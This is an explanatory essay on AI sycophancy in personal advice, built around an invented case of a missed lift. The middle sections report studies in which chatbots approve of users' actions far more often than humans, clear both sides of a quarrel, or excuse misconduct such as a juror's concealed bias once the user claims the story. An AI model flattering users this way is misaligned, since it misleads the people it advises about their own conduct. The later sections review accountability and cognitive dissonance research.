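# How agreeable AI advisers affect whether people own their mistakes

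## What it means to own a mistake, and what an agreeable AI says about it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to reply to whatever a person types. Many people use them for work and for advice about their private lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from an AI. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker Anthropic, reports that about 6% of a random sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026 were requests for personal guidance.

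Some people ask chatbots whether they behaved badly, and the chatbots often tell them that they did not, or only slightly. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means that an AI system agrees with, flatters or approves of its user more than the facts warrant. The worry is that such replies will make people slower to own a mistake, which means accepting a fair share of the blame, saying so, and repairing the harm or changing course. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were studying how people think when they expect to answer to somebody for their conduct, and why people defend past choices to keep seeing themselves as competent and decent.

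### The parts of owning a mistake

In an invented case, Ruth promises her colleague Omar a lift to a job interview on Thursday morning. She has a bad week and forgets. Omar waits outside his flat, rings her twice, and finally takes a bus, but the interviewers have gone by the time he arrives. That evening Ruth describes her week to a chatbot. She says that Omar never confirmed the time, leaves out the two calls, and asks, "Was I wrong?"

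She could own her mistake in several ways. She could admit that she said she would drive Omar and didn't turn up, which she could do without remorse. Accepting fault goes further, because it concedes that not turning up fell short of what she owed him. Accepting responsibility means treating the failure as hers to answer for, instead of blaming Omar or the week she was having. She could make repairs now by apologizing to him and perhaps writing to the employer to explain that she caused the delay. She could also change what she does in future, by putting promises in her calendar or making fewer of them.

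People can do some of these without the others. Someone might apologise well and then forget the next lift too, or set up a calendar but say nothing to the colleague who lost the interview.

Fault and responsibility are the two that people most easily confuse. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished them in his 1956 lecture "A Plea for Excuses". Someone who offers a justification accepts that she did the thing but argues that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. Ruth would have a justification if she had left Omar on the pavement because she was driving an injured child to hospital. Someone who offers an excuse, such as "I hadn't slept for three nights", concedes that the thing was bad but denies that she is fully responsible for it.

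"Accounts" (1968), by the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman, uses the same division to sort what people say when someone questions their conduct. Excuses include saying that it was an accident, that they didn't know or intend it, or that someone else is to blame, which is scapegoating. Justifications include saying that nobody was really hurt, that the victim deserved it, or that loyalty to someone else came first. Ruth's remark about Omar not confirming is a mild case of scapegoating. If she added that he'll get other interviews, she would be denying the injury.

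Ruth can own her mistake without giving up the excuses that are true. Austin observed that few excuses clear a person of all blame. Three bad nights may explain why she forgot the lift on Thursday, but not why she wrote nothing down on Monday.

Ruth should try to take an accurate share of the blame, which may be smaller than the share she first offers to take. If she wrongly decided that she had wrecked Omar's career, she would apologize for a catastrophe that hasn't happened when she could be asking the employer for another slot. Omar might reasonably have sent a message the night before, and if Ruth takes the blame for that too, he learns nothing about relying on one unconfirmed lift. The harm would be greater for someone whose partner screams at them for coming home ten minutes late, if they asked a chatbot "was I wrong?" and it encouraged them to take more blame. A chatbot that blamed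 everybody would be as useless as one that cleared everybody, because neither verdict would depend on what happened.

Some researchers now score models for both errors. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports how often a model clears people whom human readers found at fault and how often it blames people whom those readers cleared.

### Approval of the feeling, the person and the act

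Agreement is sycophantic only when it is "more than the facts warrant." If Ruth had kept her promise and Omar had overslept, a chatbot that took her side would be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each claim a user makes for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so that a grader can tell deserved agreement from agreement with a claim that called for correction.

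It also matters what the AI approves of. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy into informational, cognitive and affective kinds, depending on whether the system goes along with the user's facts, evaluations or emotions. A slightly different division is more useful for a question like Ruth's. Validation is a reply that approves of the user's feelings ("it's horrible to realise you've let someone down"), the user as a person ("you're obviously a caring colleague") or the user's act ("anyone would forget in a week like that"). Only approval of the act answers Ruth's question, and an AI can give the other two kinds while still telling her she was wrong.

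Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, show how easily researchers can mistake receptiveness for sycophancy. They took people's comments telling a stranger that he or she was in the wrong, and had a model rewrite them to acknowledge the stranger's point of view while keeping the verdict. The rewritten comments kept the verdict in 98% of cases but scored much higher on four common indicators of sycophancy. When 200 people saw original and rewritten versions side by side, they rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points better on a seven-point scale and thought the stranger would be more likely to listen to them. Readers who agreed that the stranger was in the wrong had the same preference. A chatbot's kindness about Ruth's feelings is therefore no evidence that it has excused what she did.

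Telling a model to be kinder can change its verdict, though. When Isley and colleagues simply told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive, both models' verdicts shifted in the user's favour. The shift mostly went away when the model had to decide its verdict first and reword the reply afterwards.

A reply can approve of an act without containing the words "you were right". Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the answer "You did what's right for you", which literally disagrees with the user but approves of the act. An earlier version of their paper, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), has less obvious cases. In one, a user describes growing close to a much younger man at work whose girlfriend is pregnant. A human reader answered, "It sounds bad because it's bad." Claude's reply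 dwelt on the user's pain and said that the decision to create some distance "shows your integrity". The excerpt praises the user without judging the act, and few readers would think it was critical.

Practical help can also endorse a user's account of what went wrong. If Ruth's chatbot moves straight on to a polite message asking Omar to confirm lifts the night before, it has accepted her account. Saying nothing about a user's wrongdoing can have the same effect. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses a post by a juror who recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it, and pushed the jury towards a conviction. When asked to judge the unnamed narrator, the model called this highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the user presented the post as their own and added that they had been feeling sad lately,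 the model remarked on how they had kept cool and called a sense of satisfaction understandable. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply for comparison in their experiments, and mention that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

The agreeableness of AI models is usually attributed to their training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it sample replies to imitate. Then, in preference training, people, or a second model that has learned from people's choices, pick the better of two replies, and the developers adjust the model towards the winners. Participants in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues rated approving replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, so a developer who trains on such ratings will unintentionally push the model towards agreement. But it is now less clear how much of the problem preference training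 explains. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three small open models after every stage of training, with three tests of sycophancy each. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by about 4 percentage points on average. On the test closest to personal advice, one model's score rose from 41% to 77% when it learned from the sample replies, then fell to 74% under preference training. Commercial chatbots are far bigger and may behave differently, but the sample replies that developers choose seem at least as likely a cause as the ratings.

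### How often models take the user's side

The best-known count comes from Study 1 of a paper by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave eleven models three sets of messages. The first held 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers picked posts where readers had judged the writer to be at fault. The third held 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

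For the advice requests and the harmful acts, another model labelled each reply, and the score was

approval rate = approving replies ÷ (approving replies + disapproving replies).

The models approved of the user's actions in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones. On the advice requests, their approval rate was, in the paper's words, 48% higher than that of humans. The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

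The figure in "49% more often" seems to be the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), with the human rate set to zero for the Reddit posts and the harmful acts. Most people would read it as a ratio, so that if humans approve 40 times, models approve about 60 times. The counts in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 version rule this out. In the advice cases, humans approved 39% of the time, while the eleven models ranged from 77 to 94% and averaged about 87%. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, and it means the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

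The formula also leaves out every reply that took no clear side. On the advice requests, these made up between 57 and 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. GPT-5 approved 1,186 times, disapproved 119 times and did neither 1,711 times. If all replies are counted, its approval rate falls from 91% to 39%, compared with 12% for humans. That is still about three times the human rate, but two of the smaller models, Qwen and Mistral-7B, approved about as often as humans did. The clearest finding is that GPT-5 seldom told anyone they were wrong.

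The Reddit figure has a different weakness. The human rate is 0% because the researchers selected posts whose top comment judged the writer at fault, and other people don't always agree with the top comment. Isley and colleagues asked participants about posts from the same collection on which both the top comment and a model had blamed the writer, and in 27% of the ratings the participants thought the writer was not in the wrong. Some of the models' 51% approval rate must therefore be honest disagreement. The format of the answers matters less. The approval rate was 51% when Cheng and colleagues made the models give only a verdict, and 56% when they let them write freely.

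The tests ran from March to August 2025 on models that are all now old, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Anthropic has since reported that, of roughly 38,000 real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, 9% contained sycophantic behaviour. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Claude often declared the absent partner or friend to be at fault based only on the user's account. The rate was 18% in conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had about half the rate of Opus 4.6 in a test where the model continued real conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic.

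The 9% and 51% figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the problem has nearly gone. Cheng and colleagues looked only at people whom readers had found at fault, whereas Anthropic counted everyone who wanted guidance, most of whom had presumably done nothing wrong. The grader was also a Claude model, and it saw only the user's side of the story, as the chatbot had.

A cleverer test doesn't need the Reddit verdict. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 conflicts each, told once by each party, and asked for a one-word verdict on each telling. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, she asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that clears both the mother and the child is probably agreeing with whoever is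 typing. Klem and Peters ran the test in the consumer apps and also through the API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use.

| Model, April–May 2026 | Cleared both sides, consumer app | Cleared both sides, API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

These are probably the most useful numbers for anyone in Ruth's position, since she would be using the app. They slightly overstate flattery, because in some quarrels nobody behaves badly and it is correct to clear both people. The gap between app and API results also means that the other studies, nearly all of which used the API, may not reflect what app users see. Klem and Peters also scored softer kinds of approval, but those scores are less reliable. Their AI judge found that 52% of a sample of replies accepted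 the user's framing of the story, while two human raters put it at 30% on the replies they agreed about.

The two studies that directly test whether models go easier on people for being their users reached different results. Li and colleagues had seven models comment on 200 Reddit posts about an unnamed narrator, then sent the same posts as if the user had written them. Between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgements disappeared. GPT-5 dropped 41% of its critical judgements, while only 3.5% of its lenient ones turned critical. Isley and colleagues ran a similar test on three newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They scored each of 200 posts 1 if the model was softer when the story was the user's own, 0 if it was harsher and ½ if there was no difference. The three models averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so on average they did not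 favour the user.

Newer models may be better, but the studies also differ in design. Li and colleagues asked for a comment on the narrator's actions in one condition and gave no instruction in the other, so part of the gap they found may come from the request itself. Isley and colleagues counted only the verdict on the act and ignored the reply's tone and severity.

Even the newer models were far from strict. Out of 1,892 posts where the top comment blamed the writer, the three models blamed the writer in 869 to 975, or about half, although some of the remaining replies may have blamed both parties. That is not obviously different from the 2025 figure of 51%. Isley and colleagues add that the leniency seems to extend to strangers, so "flattery" may be the wrong word for it. But their stranger's version only renamed the writer "Person A" and kept the events as the writer had told them. If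 Ruth's message were changed in this way, both versions would mention that Omar never confirmed the time but leave out that he rang her twice.

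## Accountability: when having to answer to someone improves thinking

Ruth would probably write a different message if she knew that Omar was going to read it, since she could hardly leave out his two calls. Psychologists call this accountability, the expectation that you will have to explain and justify your conduct to an audience, which can be a single person. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, a review of research on accountability at work, treat it as a state of mind. The evaluation may never happen, but the person must believe that it could, that they might have to explain themselves, and that something good or bad depends on how it goes. So Ruth is accountable on Thursday night if she expects her manager to ask about Omar's interview, even if the manager never does.

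Having to answer to someone has mixed effects on how people think. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on managing intelligence analysts, lists experiments in which accountable people estimated probabilities better and took evidence against their own hypothesis more seriously. It also lists experiments in which they became more defensive or let irrelevant details distract them.

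The results differ partly because accountability takes many forms. Tetlock and Mellers break it down by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. In Ruth's case, it matters whom she answers to, since Omar, her manager and her mother would ask her different things. It also matters whether she has to explain the missed interview or how she came to forget a promise. Timing matters too, since she may learn that she will have to explain herself while she is still making up her mind, or after she has told half the office that Omar never confirmed. Finally, it matters whether she already knows what her listener thinks.

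### Agreeing, self-criticism and bolstering

The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed in 1985 that people have three main ways of coping with accountability. He assumed that they want the approval of whoever they answer to and that they avoid mental effort when they can.

People who have to answer to an audience find it easiest to adopt the audience's view if they know what it is and haven't yet committed themselves. Ruth, for example, may find it easy to complain about Omar to a manager who already thinks he is unreliable. If people don't know the audience's view, they can't do this, so they look for the weak points in their own position before somebody else raises them. Tetlock called this preemptive self-criticism. But if they have already committed themselves, backing down would look weak, so they put most of their thought into reasons why they were right and their critics are wrong.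 This is called defensive bolstering.

People can combine these responses. Someone who has to answer to a stranger might both criticise her own position and shift it towards her best guess of what the stranger thinks.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all three predictions in one experiment. They asked 325 people, apparently students at the University of California, about four policies: minority quotas in hiring and university admissions, charging tuition at the university, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty.

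The researchers randomly varied whom the subjects expected to answer to. They promised one group complete anonymity, had them use a code number instead of a name, and said that the answers would go to researchers at another institution. They told a second group that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another subject in a taped conversation, without indicating that person's politics. The other two groups expected the same kind of conversation, one with a partner described as consistently liberal and the other with a partner described as consistently conservative.

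They also varied the order of the tasks. Half the subjects spent five minutes per issue writing their private thoughts, then rated each policy on scales such as "unfair" to "fair". The other half rated the policies first. Subjects with a partner knew the partner would see their ratings, so those who rated first had committed themselves before they started writing.

Trained coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which depends on how many sides of an issue a person recognises and how well they connect them. One subject, who scored 1, called the death penalty barbaric, quoted the commandment against killing and couldn't see why anyone disagreed. Another, who scored 3, was torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person. A third, who scored 5, compared the viewpoints of victims and criminals and then worked out when an execution would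 be acceptable. Nobody scored 7. The coders ignored which side the writer took, and one of the two didn't know the hypotheses or the conditions.

The averages for the eight groups are below. The stands also run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.

| Expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Stand, thoughts first | Stand, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
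| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Expecting to answer to a stranger with unknown views made people more self-critical if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a stand, but less self-critical if they had already taken one. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those who expected to face the stranger scored 2.05, against 1.56 for those who answered to nobody. Among people who had already taken a stand, those who expected to face the stranger scored 1.39, against 1.64 for those who answered to nobody.

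Tetlock and colleagues found that taking a stand simplified people's thinking only when they also had to answer for it. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the same effect even without anyone to answer to, because people like to feel consistent. Anonymous subjects scored 1.64 for complexity after taking a stand and 1.56 before, which is no real difference. However, the complexity score may have missed some people privately bolstering their positions. Most of the subjects were liberals, and anonymous subjects listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue if they had already taken a stand and 1.75 if they hadn't.

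People moved towards the views of a liberal or conservative partner only if they wrote down their thoughts first. Those who gave their opinions straight away answered much the same whoever the partner was. This was also a surprise, because Tetlock had thought of agreeing with the audience as a lazy reflex, which should happen whether or not people have had time to think. When the researchers adjusted for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed, the shift shrank but did not disappear. The researchers suggest that subjects tried to see the issue as the partner would, and partly persuaded themselves of that view.

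Here the people who stopped to think were the ones who conformed, so telling people to stop and think may not work as well as it would if conformity were just a reflex. If Ruth is about to talk to a friend who always takes her side, she might spend ten minutes beforehand collecting the arguments her friend would make.

The improvement from facing a stranger was also small. Even the best group averaged 2.05, short of the 3 that coders gave to someone clearly ambivalent. A more complex answer also isn't necessarily a more accurate one. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock explained that presidents count as more complex if they use many qualifiers such as "however" and "although". People often use those words to make excuses, too. "I forgot, and Omar lost his chance because of me" would probably score 1. "I did forget, although he never confirmed, and it had been an awful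 week" would probably score higher, but it isn't obviously a better way of owning the mistake. The 1989 experiment shows when people consider more sides of a question, but not that they judge themselves more fairly as a result.

### What kind of audience helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the following decade's research to determine when accountability reduces errors of judgement, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. According to Hall and colleagues' summary of the review, accountability usually improves judgement when people learn before deciding that they will have to answer to someone whose views they don't know. People who know the audience's preferences tend to choose the option that is easiest to defend, and people who learn about the audience only after acting tend to justify or excuse what they did.

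That last condition differs slightly from Tetlock's 1989 study. All of his accountable subjects knew about the conversation from the start, but only some wrote down an answer before thinking it through. An early warning may therefore not be enough. If Ruth knows on Thursday that she will see her manager on Friday, but spends the evening telling friends that Omar should have confirmed, she will arrive with a position to defend.

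Accountable people become more careful and more willing to update their beliefs when their audience wants accuracy, according to Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, which draws on Lerner and Tetlock. They point out that an audience that rewarded forecasters for being funny would get jokes instead of good forecasts.

It also seems to help if the audience knows something about the subject. Tetlock and colleagues compare their own work with experiments in which people expected to pass on their views to someone with no independent knowledge of the subject. Those people became more inclined to explain another person's behaviour by his character and overlook his circumstances, whereas people who expected to justify their views became less inclined to. If the same applies to quarrels, Ruth will be harder on Omar when she describes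 him to someone who has never met him than when she has to defend her opinion to someone who knows them both.

### Students who marked their own essays

*Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002) is more relevant to whether people own their mistakes than the research on opinions about nuclear weapons, because its participants judged their own work. Self-enhancement is the habit of rating oneself too generously. In four experiments, undergraduates at the University of North Carolina wrote a one-page essay about whether the United States should explore Mars (or Saturn, in the later experiments) and then graded it on qualities such as clarity, style and logic.

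Before grading their own work, some of the students learned that they would have to explain, justify and defend their grades to a graduate student called Chris Becker. The others believed their grades were anonymous. In the first experiment, with 77 students, those who had to defend their grades gave themselves an average of 6.31 on a nine-point scale, and the others 6.82. In the second, with 82 students and an eleven-point scale, the averages were 7.71 and 9.43. Students graded themselves somewhat lower if Chris was a star doctoral student than if Chris was a high school student, but having to defend the grades lowered them in both cases.

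The other two experiments tested which part of accountability mattered. In the third, with 150 students, one group had to defend their grades in writing but without giving their names. Their grades averaged 7.94, which was not significantly different from the 8.27 average of students who didn't have to defend anything. Students who had to defend their grades under their own names averaged 7.21. Having to give reasons therefore made little difference unless someone could identify who had given them.

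In the fourth experiment, with 115 students, the researchers told some students that Chris was very judgmental, would weigh every sentence and would write down his or her impressions in a notebook. They told others that Chris was completely non-judgmental and would avoid forming any impression. Students gave themselves lower grades only when they had to defend those grades and expected Chris to judge what they said. These students averaged 6.37. Accountable students who expected the non-judgmental Chris averaged 7.78, almost the same as the 7.79 among students who weren't accountable to anyone. Students who expected the judgmental Chris to read their essay but didn't have to defend their grades averaged 8.08.

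Why this happened is less certain. Sedikides and colleagues think that expecting to be judged makes people look for their own weaknesses. Students who expected the harsher Chris did report thinking more about their faults as writers (4.47 against 3.65 on a seven-point scale), but they reported this after they had graded the essays. The researchers also asked directly how much the students expected to be evaluated, and the answers for the two versions of Chris were too close to tell apart (4.39 and 4.03).

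A lower grade isn't necessarily a fairer one, either. Sedikides and colleagues compared the groups with each other, not with marks from an independent examiner, so the students who gave themselves 6.37 may have been too hard on themselves. Some may have privately thought their essay was excellent and marked it down to avoid looking conceited in front of Chris. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate a change of mind from a show of modesty. This matters if we hope accountability will help people own their mistakes, because Ruth could also take more than her share of the blame just to placate a stern listener.

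The timing is more encouraging. The students had finished their essays but not yet graded them when they heard that they would have to defend the grades, so accountability affected how they judged work they could no longer change. Sedikides and colleagues suspected that students who graded first and learned about Chris afterwards would have defended their grades instead. By Thursday evening Ruth can't undo the missed lift, but she may not yet have decided whose fault it was.

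These experiments and the 1989 one suggest that the audience should be one that will judge the account and whose verdict isn't settled in advance. Evaluative accountability here means having to answer to such an audience. A non-judgmental Chris doesn't meet the first requirement, and a friend who always agrees with Ruth doesn't meet the second.

### Answering for the result or for how one got there

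People answer for results under outcome accountability, and for how they went about things under process accountability. If Ruth's manager asks why Omar missed his interview, part of the answer is luck, because the interviewers might have stayed another half hour. The manager could instead ask how Ruth keeps track of her promises, and she would have to say that she doesn't write them down.

Laboratory experiments have mostly favoured process accountability. In the best-known example, a 1996 study by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, people who answered for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014). Probabilities are well calibrated if, for instance, things called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting at a baseball batter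 to get a hit, which doesn't tell him how to do what he already wants to do.

Patil and colleagues doubt that this comparison was fair. In most of the experiments, people who answered for their process did not know which procedures the evaluator would approve of, while people who answered for outcomes often knew what would count as a good answer. On Tetlock's theory, facing an audience with unknown views could by itself have improved the process groups' thinking. In a real organisation, people usually know which procedures the boss likes and may follow them without much thought.

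They also suspect that tone made a difference. Researchers often told the process groups that someone would interview them about how they had reached their decisions, which suggests interest and respect. They offered some of the outcome groups only a bonus for good results. "Help us to understand why you see things as you do" and "justify your views" both ask for an explanation, but the second sounds accusatory. When Patil and colleagues wrote, nobody had properly tested how much such wording matters. If it does matter, Ruth's manager could ask a searching question without making her defensive.

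Later results are mixed. Across three studies, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability on relatively simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) reports the null result stated in its title.

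The largest test is a forecasting tournament that Chang and colleagues ran from August 2014 to June 2015. It had 1,850 participants and 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by the end of 2014. Everyone in the main comparison received the same training. The researchers then judged one group on accuracy alone, another on the quality of its reasoning and effort, and a hybrid group on both.

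Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives 75% to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew as the tournament went on.

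Among individual forecasters, the process group did worse by only about 0.018, and on another measure of accuracy the gap wasn't statistically reliable. The process group also explained its reasoning better. Forecasters who read its comments changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for comments from the outcome group, and 85% of all such changes were improvements. An unaccountable group did much worse than the outcome group it was compared with (0.411 against 0.282), but the unaccountable group received no feedback, and Chang and colleagues admit that the two groups were poorly matched.

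The process group's task also differed from the laboratory tasks. Its members had studied official guidelines for good forecasting, and their score depended partly on how well they applied them. They therefore knew roughly what the audience wanted, and Patil and colleagues expected process accountability to lose its benefits in that situation.

The tournament is probably weak evidence against asking Ruth how she came to forget. The forecasters could learn from their results because they found out what had happened on question after question for ten months. Ruth has only one missed lift to learn from, and how much harm it did depended partly on chance.

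### From students and opinions to real wrongdoing

Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 266 accountability experiments in 211 studies up to 2016. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) reports that about 83% of this literature comes from laboratories and 73% uses student samples. For a more realistic test, the researchers adapted an experiment Tetlock published in 1983 and gave professional regulators, as well as students, a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountable regulators took longer over the case, remembered the facts better and weren't unduly swayed by what they read last. The researchers also looked at integrative reasoning, the closest measure to Tetlock's complexity score, but their abstract doesn't list it among the improvements. The professionals were more accurate than the students, so effects found in student samples may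 be smaller in experienced people.

Other professionals behaved more like Tetlock's conformists. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could instead push them towards whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. Ruth's colleagues could have the same effect on her if the acceptable view in their office is that Omar should have taken a taxi.

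Workplace research also shows that accountability can be unpleasant. Hall and colleagues cite some studies that link it to job satisfaction, others that link it to tension, and one in which it made things worse for employees with abusive supervisors. In the 1989 experiment, subjects who expected to defend their opinions were more nervous than the anonymous ones, but also had more fun.

None of these experiments involved a victim. A student who changed her mind about the death penalty had nobody to apologise to, and she had been committed to her opinion for only a few minutes. Ruth has hurt someone, and if she admits it, she could lose Omar's friendship and her reputation at work. She therefore probably feels more pressure to defend herself than Tetlock's participants did, but also more pressure to say whatever will calm Omar down.

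Ruth can be fairly sure that Omar is angry and blames her, so he isn't an audience with unknown views either. Tetlock's theory would predict that if she hasn't yet taken a position, she will move towards his and apologise, perhaps also taking the blame for his failure to confirm. If she has already said that it was his fault, she is more likely to argue. A fair-minded manager who hasn't heard the story is closer to the stranger in the experiment, and Ruth might prepare for that conversation by asking herself what she would say about the calendar.

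Unlike most subjects in these experiments, Ruth also controls the evidence. Chris Becker was going to see the essay, but Ruth's manager will hear about the two phone calls only if Ruth or Omar mentions them. An audience that wants the truth can still reach the wrong verdict if it hears only one side, and Ruth may guess this while deciding what to say.

The finding that anonymous subjects' thinking stayed just as complex after they had taken a stand is probably the least safe to apply to personal mistakes. Being wrong about university tuition doesn't make anyone a bad person, but forgetting a friend's interview might make Ruth feel like one. She could start looking for reasons why it wasn't her fault before anyone had asked, so we can't assume that she would think honestly in private.

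## Self-justification: why people defend choices already made

Alone on Thursday night, Ruth might tell herself that a lift is a favour, not a promise, or that Omar could have called a taxi. This is self-justification, which means defending a past choice to keep seeing oneself as competent and decent. By the time she talks to her fair-minded manager, she may already have convinced herself.

### Cognitive dissonance

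The best-known explanation is the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger proposed that having two conflicting thoughts, such as "I smoke" and "smoking causes cancer", is unpleasant, and that people want to get rid of the conflict much as hungry people want to eat. A smoker can quit, decide that the evidence is weak, or add a thought that makes the conflict seem smaller, such as "my grandmother smoked and lived to ninety". People tend to change whatever is easiest. Nobody can change a past act, so after a mistake people often adjust their beliefs about it instead.

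Festinger and James Carlsmith tested this in 1959. They had students do very dull tasks and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than the students who got $20 did. On Festinger's account, $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 wasn't, so the students who got $1 came to believe what they had said, which made it less of a lie.

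Elliot Aronson, who had studied under Festinger, thought the theory was too vague about which clashes bother people. He argued that dissonance is strongest when an act conflicts with a person's view of herself. Telling a stranger that a dull task is fun disturbs only someone who thinks she is honest. This version predicts that people who think highly of themselves have more to defend. If Ruth prides herself on being reliable, admitting that she forgot something threatens her view of herself. A colleague who considers himself hopeless with dates could admit the same lapse easily, although he might also see no point in trying to prevent another.

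People can reduce dissonance without changing their opinions. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier experiments in which people played down the importance of what they had done or denied responsibility for it. These responses resemble the accounts that Scott and Lyman collected from people who had to explain themselves to others. Ruth could give herself the same excuses she would give Omar.

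### The replication in 39 laboratories

Much of the evidence for dissonance comes from induced compliance experiments, in which researchers have people write an argument for something they oppose and then check whether their opinions have changed. The researchers tell some participants that they are free to refuse and instruct the others to write. People who had no choice can blame the experimenter, so the theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their minds more.

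Psychologists measure such differences with Cohen's d, which is

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Two earlier meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of many others, put the average effect in induced-compliance experiments at 0.51 and 0.81. The experiment that Vaidis and colleagues chose to repeat, by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper in 1983, had only ten people in each group and an effect of 2.40. That is larger than the difference in height between men and women, so it was almost certainly an overestimate.

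The new version involved 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Nearly all the laboratories told students that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments. One group wrote arguments in favour of the rise after an experimenter reminded them that the choice was "completely up to you" and they signed a form. A second group wrote the same arguments but were just told to begin. A third group was also free to refuse, but only had to suggest other topics for a future committee. Most of the students had given their opinion of the fee rise at least a week earlier.

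The averages below use a 1-to-9 scale for support for the policy and freedom to refuse, and a 1-to-5 scale for feeling conflicted.

| Group | Felt free to refuse | Support afterwards | Change in support | Felt conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

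Students who were free to refuse felt freer than students who had simply followed instructions, but the two groups' support for the policy afterwards was almost the same (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The study was large enough to detect even a small effect of being free to refuse. Several of the laboratories had found this effect in the past, and the results didn't differ reliably between laboratories.

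Many of the older studies left out people who refused to write the essay or who wrote against the policy. These people probably had the strongest opinions, so leaving them out made the remaining participants look easier to persuade. In the replication, Vaidis and colleagues kept everyone in their main analysis. When they left out these students, as the older studies had, choice still made no difference.

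This matters for owning mistakes because choice makes an act one's own. If people justify their actions because they feel responsible for them, the students who could have refused should have changed their minds more than the other students. The two groups differed widely in how free they felt (d = 0.77), so their opinions should have differed at least somewhat, even if the other students didn't feel completely forced (their average of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale).

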